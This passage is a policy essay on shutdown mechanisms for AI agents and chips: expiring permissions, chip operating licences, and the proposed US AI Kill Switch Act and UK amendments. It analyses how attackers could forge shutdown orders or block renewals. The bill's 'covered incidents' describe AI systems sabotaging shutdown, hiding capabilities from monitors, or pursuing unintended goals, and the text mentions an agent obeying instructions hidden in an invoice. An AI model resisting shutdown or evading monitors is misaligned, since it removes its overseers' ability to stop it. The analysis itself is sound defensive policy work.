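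### How long a permission should last

If permissions last an hour and are renewed after 30 minutes, each agent normally has between 30 and 60 minutes left. An outage of under 30 minutes stops no agents if renewals resume quickly afterwards. If the agents renew at evenly spread times, a 45-minute outage stops half of them and an hour-long outage stops them all. A revoked agent may keep running for up to an hour, and for 45 minutes on average, if nothing else stops it.

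More generally, suppose a permission lasts for a time *L* and is renewed every *R*. An outage shorter than *L* − *R* stops no agents, and one of length *L* stops all of them. An outage of length *d* between *L* − *R* and *L* stops a fraction (*d* − (*L* − *R*))/*R* of the agents.

| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Agents survive an outage of just under | Revoked agent may run for up to |
|---|---|---|---|
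| 1 minute | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 1 week | 1 day | 6 days | 1 week |

Renewing more often lets agents keep working through longer outages without letting a revoked agent run any longer, but it increases traffic. For 10,000 agents, renewing every five minutes instead of every 30 raises the load from about 333 renewals a minute to 2,000. However often they renew, agents can't keep working through an outage longer than *L*, so a company whose agents must work through an eight-hour outage has to accept that a revoked agent might run for more than eight hours.

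An hour is too long for the fastest failures, since Knight Capital lost its $460 million in 45 minutes. The company should therefore keep its ordinary stop command and use expiry as a backup for when somebody blocks that command. It can also vary the lifetime by action. Permission to make payments above $100,000 might last five minutes, while permission to read invoices might last a day. A short attack that blocked renewals would then delay mainly the large payments.

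### Staggered expiry

The timing of renewals matters as much as their frequency. If all 10,000 agents renewed at 09:30 and their old permissions expired at 10:00, an attacker could stop the whole fleet by blocking renewals from 09:29 to 10:00. If renewals were evenly spread, the same 31-minute outage would stop about 333 agents.

Spreading out the expiry times also gives staff a warning. The first permissions expire after half an hour and the rest follow at about 333 a minute, so if staff restore renewals ten minutes after the first agent stops, about 6,700 agents keep running without interruption.

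Permissions can still expire after the service is restored. After a 29-minute outage, almost 9,700 agents request renewal at once, some with only a minute left. If the identity system can issue 500 permissions a minute and handles requests in random order, clearing them takes about 20 minutes, and roughly 3,000 agents' permissions expire while they wait. Renewing the permissions closest to expiry first can prevent this.

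### Several issuers, and renewal without a network

A company can set up three independent issuers and let any one of them renew a permission. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be down about one-millionth of the time. But a thief with one issuer's key could keep any agent running, and a revocation works only once all three issuers have received it.

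If two of the three have to sign, the thief needs two keys, and renewals fail about 0.03% of the time. If all three have to sign, renewals fail about 3% of the time, and an attacker can stop the fleet by disabling any one signer. Requiring a quorum for renewals therefore makes a false shutdown easier to cause, unlike requiring one for stop orders, which makes it harder.

Staff could also renew permissions by hand. They might keep a signing device in a safe, use it during an outage to issue one-day permissions, and carry these to the gateway. Issuing permissions in advance is more convenient but extends the time a revoked agent can run. An agent with five unused one-day permissions could keep running for five days. An attacker might also cause an outage to get emergency permissions for an agent he controls, so whoever opens the safe needs a copy of the stop list that can be read without the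 network.

### Operating licences for AI chips

The largest proposals for expiring permissions concern AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if its software was out of date, or if it lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, so smuggled chips would stop working. A lapsed licence would also stop every agent and any other computation running on the chip.

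*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a firmware update might add to existing chips within a year. Each licence is a small signed file that allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip records the licence's number so that the licence can't be reused, counts down the cycles, and halts at zero unless it finds another licence. Owners of chips with no internet connection could e-mail the chips' identifiers to the regulator and load the licences themselves.

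Chips could store several licences to avoid interruptions, but owners might then stockpile them and keep using the chips after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant new ones. Choosing how many licences to allow in advance involves the same trade-off as choosing how long an agent's permission lasts.

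Someone with the right equipment could tamper with the firmware version. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, with every block controlling an essential function. A block generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, and an authoriser returns a licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to the block's allowance, which falls with every operation. To use the chip without licences, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie chose a dead man's switch because an off signal can't reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

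Petrie also considers attacks on the renewals. If someone cuts the network, licences that last for days would give staff time to restore it, or to deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. If someone destroys every copy of the signing keys, the chips are permanently disabled. A software company in that position could install new keys, but Petrie's main design hard-wires the matching public keys into the chip. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

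Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, so an attacker who briefly cut the power to a data centre and blocked its renewals could stop every chip there, even if the licences had days left. The firmware design is better protected against this because a chip can load a stored licence after a restart, although it loses whatever remained on the old one.

Petrie suggests a quorum to protect the keys, and in his earlier paper he mentions requiring perhaps two thirds of the approved regulators to sign. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so an attacker who disabled four could stop every renewal. In one rough calculation, Petrie estimates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block a day, would need about 23,000 licences a second. People couldn't review that many individually, so the quorum would have to consist of automated systems, all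 of which would need to be online or have good backups.

A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for reduced capacity instead, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. That might be enough to save work in progress, but a day's normal computing would take more than three months, so an extortionist would have almost as much leverage as with a full stop.

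None of this is close to use. Ansari considers embedded off-switches technically plausible but says they have no working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build secure enough hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take another four years to become widespread.

### NVIDIA's objection

Supporters of chip licences acknowledge that attackers could use them for denial of service. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that malicious people, or even misaligned AI systems, could use a remote disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or endangering lives. For this warning they cite Anderson and Fuloria's work on electricity meters. They call hardware enforcement highly speculative and think remote enforcement may be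 warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports licence renewal more strongly, presenting it as a "pause button" with which governments or international bodies could halt AI development that needs a lot of computing. The main enforcement risk it identifies is forged licences, which would keep chips running when they should stop, but an attacker who wanted to stop the chips would not need to forge a licence.

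NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected kill switches altogether in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and create single points of failure. It compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip.

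Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because Chinese customers would be reluctant to buy chips that Washington could turn off. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) reports that the statement followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in the company's chips. Its commercial interest is a reason to read the statement carefully, but the risk it describes is real.

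Part of NVIDIA's objection doesn't apply to operating licences. NVIDIA objects to controls that disable chips without the user's knowledge, but an owner who has to request renewals knows about the licence. CNAS had already argued that chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and that it should apply mainly to data-centre chips, which would exclude most of the medical scanners and game consoles NVIDIA lists as at risk. Later the same year, CNAS (2024) cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that allows only legitimate system software to run, as a hardware control that protects customers. But that control benefits the iPhone's owner, whereas a regulator could use a chip licence against the chip's owner, which is the point of the parking-brake comparison.

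The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie's thousands of blocks remove it from the chip, but the chips still depend on whoever issues the licences. Separate keys for different batches would limit the damage if a key were stolen, and several issuers could cover for one another. Ansari thinks the main objection is political, because whoever can disable chips remotely gains leverage that many states would find unacceptable. He notes that nobody has designed a detailed system for sharing this authority among countries. NVIDIA therefore seems right about the danger, at least for now, but in its statement the company doesn't weigh that danger against the harm unlicensed chips might do.

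### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, deals with tracking the location of chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills on China's access to advanced chips to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

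The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the committee's version told the department to study further safeguards. Neither report mentions an off-switch or an operating licence, though the further safeguards could presumably include licences.

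NVIDIA and other companies had said through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. NVIDIA has since announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The article describes checks on the chips' identity and location, but no way to shut them down.

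Location tracking could still become an expiring permission. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location the system can't verify. One way to check location is for a server at a known place to send the chip a question and time the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner, but anyone who controls part of the network can delay it. The delay is a nuisance if a late reply leads only to an inspection, but with region locking it would be enough to shut down chips that were where they should be.

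## Government orders to shut AI systems down

A government can stop an AI system without special hardware by ordering the company that runs it to use its kill switch. Such an order can cause a wrongful shutdown if an impostor forges it, officials issue it by mistake, or a minister uses a genuine power for a bad purpose. If the manufacturer's model provider received such an order, the payments agent would stop, along with the agents of every other customer using that model.

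Governments can already restrict models under older laws. The US Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their cyber capabilities, according to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

### What the House bill would allow

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lieu's published draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated ten days earlier. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Kill Switch Act*, gives the same revenue and computing thresholds, deadlines and fines as the draft.

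The draft covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

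The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement, so this isn't dual control. Outside structured testing, any of the following counts as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
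- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

An attacker could cause some of these incidents. The first isn't limited to sabotage by a particular party, so a person who jams a company's stop command might give the government grounds to act. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which would meet the fourth. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a single hijacked payments agent should lead to the suspension of one account. The attacker would still need the Secretary to overreact for the whole model to be shut down.

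The draft also describes graduated measures, including throttling a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving those services would do the most to reduce the harm from a false shutdown. However, the department has to consider these measures, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, only when it writes its general rules. The draft does not require the Secretary to find out which hospitals use a model before ordering it shut down, although an order that ignored them might not be proportionate.

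A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which makes a mistaken shutdown much easier to reverse. It must also preserve the model's operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied.

### A week without a stay

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout, so a company that used the full 48 hours could be shut down for a week before it got an answer.

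It also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Such courts can usually suspend an order while they consider a case, but the draft doesn't mention this. The draft also doesn't give orders an expiry date. If each order lapsed after, say, three days unless the Secretary renewed it, a mistaken one would end by itself, though a real danger might return if officials missed the deadline.

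The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum emergency fine is nearly 15 times that revenue. Such a company would surely comply before contesting the order. A company that takes in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, might lose more by shutting its system down than by paying the fine, though the Attorney General could still take it to court.

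It is unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the break-in began in a structured test involving a model that OpenAI had not released.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it. The Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew. If officials would operate this button themselves, it would need much stronger protection than an order that a company's staff can check.

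### Checking that an order is genuine

The House draft requires the company to confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order, but doesn't specify how the company should verify that the order came from the Secretary. It also doesn't require companies to secure the shutdown capability they must build.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give the department direct access to developers' servers or create a universal switch. Without such a switch, an attacker could not stop every large American model by stealing one government key, and would instead have to persuade each company's staff that a fake order was real.

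American technology companies can hand over customer data without a court order when police say they need it for an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who forged emergency requests from police in 2021. Some of the forgeries came from hacked police email accounts, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed them. A forged shutdown order would put staff under the same time pressure, and the risk of a $20 million daily fine would add to it.

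Under a Department of Homeland Security protocol called Standard Operating Procedure 303, officials can ask mobile-phone companies to shut down their networks in an emergency, for example when terrorists might use phones to set off bombs. A coordinating centre in the department authenticates the request and asks a set list of questions about whether the shutdown is necessary. When a privacy group sued to see the protocol, the department argued that publishing it would help people impersonate the officials involved. Much of the procedure would also suit AI companies.

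The simplest check is probably to call the department back on a number agreed in advance, which might take five minutes. The draft seems to allow time for this, because it requires companies to act "as soon as practicable" and doesn't count a trivial violation that they correct within 30 days. The department must also publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and these could include signed orders and a return call.

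### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them.

| | House bill (sponsor's draft) | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped cause a compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
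| Second approval | None | None |
| Protection of the order | None | Secure channels and regular exercises |
| Report to legislature | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days |
| Before restarting | No conditions | Incident report and measures against recurrence |

NC12 sets a higher threshold for harm than the House draft. It defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. One misbehaving payments agent would not meet this definition. But shutting down a data centre can affect many customers who have nothing to do with the AI system, so NC12 is safer when the minister can target the system alone.

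The secure channels would make an order harder to forge, but they would not help if an intruder took over the minister's end. The exercises have to show that staff can receive an order safely and carry it out. They would also teach staff what a genuine order looks like, which makes a false one easier to spot. NC12 doesn't require staff to practise restarting.

Under NC12, the minister, or someone the minister designates, could close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed an operator was breaking the rules. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. NC12 doesn't expressly give the same right to an operator that obeyed the original order, so that operator would presumably have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The House draft doesn't provide for compensation.

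### How a review can prolong a false shutdown

Under NC12, a data centre could not resume operations after a shutdown until it had reported the incident and taken measures to prevent a recurrence. This makes sense after a real emergency, because an early restart could bring the same dangerous system back online. A compulsory review after OpenAI's earlier warning signs might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

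After a mistaken order, the same review only adds to the damage. If officials realise after two hours that there was no emergency, and the data centre needs six more hours to restart, its customers lose eight hours of service. If the restart has to wait for a five-day review, they lose 128 hours. The operator also has to prevent a repeat of an incident that never happened, although the actual fault was the government's decision, which the operator can't correct.

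A forged order should be easier to deal with, since the review applies only after somebody has used the last-resort powers, and a forger hasn't used them. But the government would need to confirm quickly that the order was forged, because until then the operator would risk committing an offence by restarting.

The regulations could include a faster route for false alarms. If the Secretary of State withdrew an order because there had been no emergency, the operator could restart after checking only that no intruder was in its systems, and complete the report later. Like any other restart command, the withdrawal would need as much protection as the shutdown order.

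### The Lords amendment and the government's reply

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. NC12 evidently wasn't added, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar emergency powers when the bill reached the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* adds that he wanted the government to use them only as a last resort.

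The British government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" in September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, likewise said that an emergency switch-off would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

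This is a good answer to anyone who expects a British switch to stop an American model, but it doesn't address a dangerous system running in a British data centre. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says one reason he supports NC12 is that it would help the government intervene if somebody used British data centres to launch cyber-attacks.

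False activation also matters relatively more because Britain's reach is limited. A British order could not stop a foreign model from doing harm abroad, but a false order could still cut off access for every British hospital that used the model.

The government rejected a kill switch but proposed powers that could have some of the same effect. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes government clauses that would let the Secretary of State direct certain organisations to stop using, or to disable, a supplier's goods or services on national security grounds. The clauses seem broad enough to cover an AI service that supports an essential activity, though they aren't specific to AI. Directions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the Secretary of State would normally have to consult both the organisation and the supplier first.

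Two features would make these directions easier to forge. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, another minister, could issue them as well, so an impostor would have a second office to imitate. The government could also forbid the recipient to reveal that a direction exists. Someone who received a forged direction with a secrecy clause might be afraid to ask the supplier or another company about it. The rules should make clear that the recipient may always check with the department.

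The government tabled another amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government stop AI cyber-security incidents from happening again, with secondary legislation to follow. Parliament could still adopt a kill switch, but the government's opposition makes that unlikely.

### Should a government hold this power?

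Lieu argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The best reason is that a company loses revenue for every hour its model is off, so it may wait too long to shut it down. A government may also have intelligence that the company lacks, or see the same danger at several companies at once.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, doubts that officials could act in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He offers no evidence for that comparison, but the draft supports his doubt about speed. It would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident, whereas Knight Capital's failure lasted 45 minutes. A government order is therefore more useful against a company that refuses to stop than against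 a danger that spreads in minutes.

Thierer also warns that companies may do only what the rules require, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". His warning applies to the kill switch, because a company could comply with the draft by building a switch that can stop its whole model but is poorly protected.

Officials have misused a shutdown power before. In August 2011 the operator of San Francisco's BART trains cut off mobile-phone service in several of its stations for about three hours to hinder a protest against its police. The order was genuine, so checking a signature or calling back to confirm it would not have stopped it. Under the House draft, once a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary could order a company to suspend accounts that he considers likely to break the law or the model's terms of service. A dishonest Secretary could use this power against critics.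 The proportionality requirement, the report to Congress and court review would all make this harder, but the court would probably rule only after the accounts had been suspended.

An American order could also cause damage abroad. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that reliance on foreign technology companies already gives foreign powers an effective kill switch over Britain's critical infrastructure. He wants the government to buy British technology first, which would benefit his company, but Britain does depend on foreign suppliers. The House draft requires companies to notify users, including those abroad, where practicable, but it doesn't require the Secretary to consult or warn other governments. In June, British MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy to reduce such dependence, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network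 and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Companies that use AI agents can prepare without waiting for either legislature to act. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises them to consider shutdown capabilities in their contracts with suppliers. The manufacturer could ask its model provider how it would verify a government order, how much warning customers would get, and whether an earlier version of the model would keep running.
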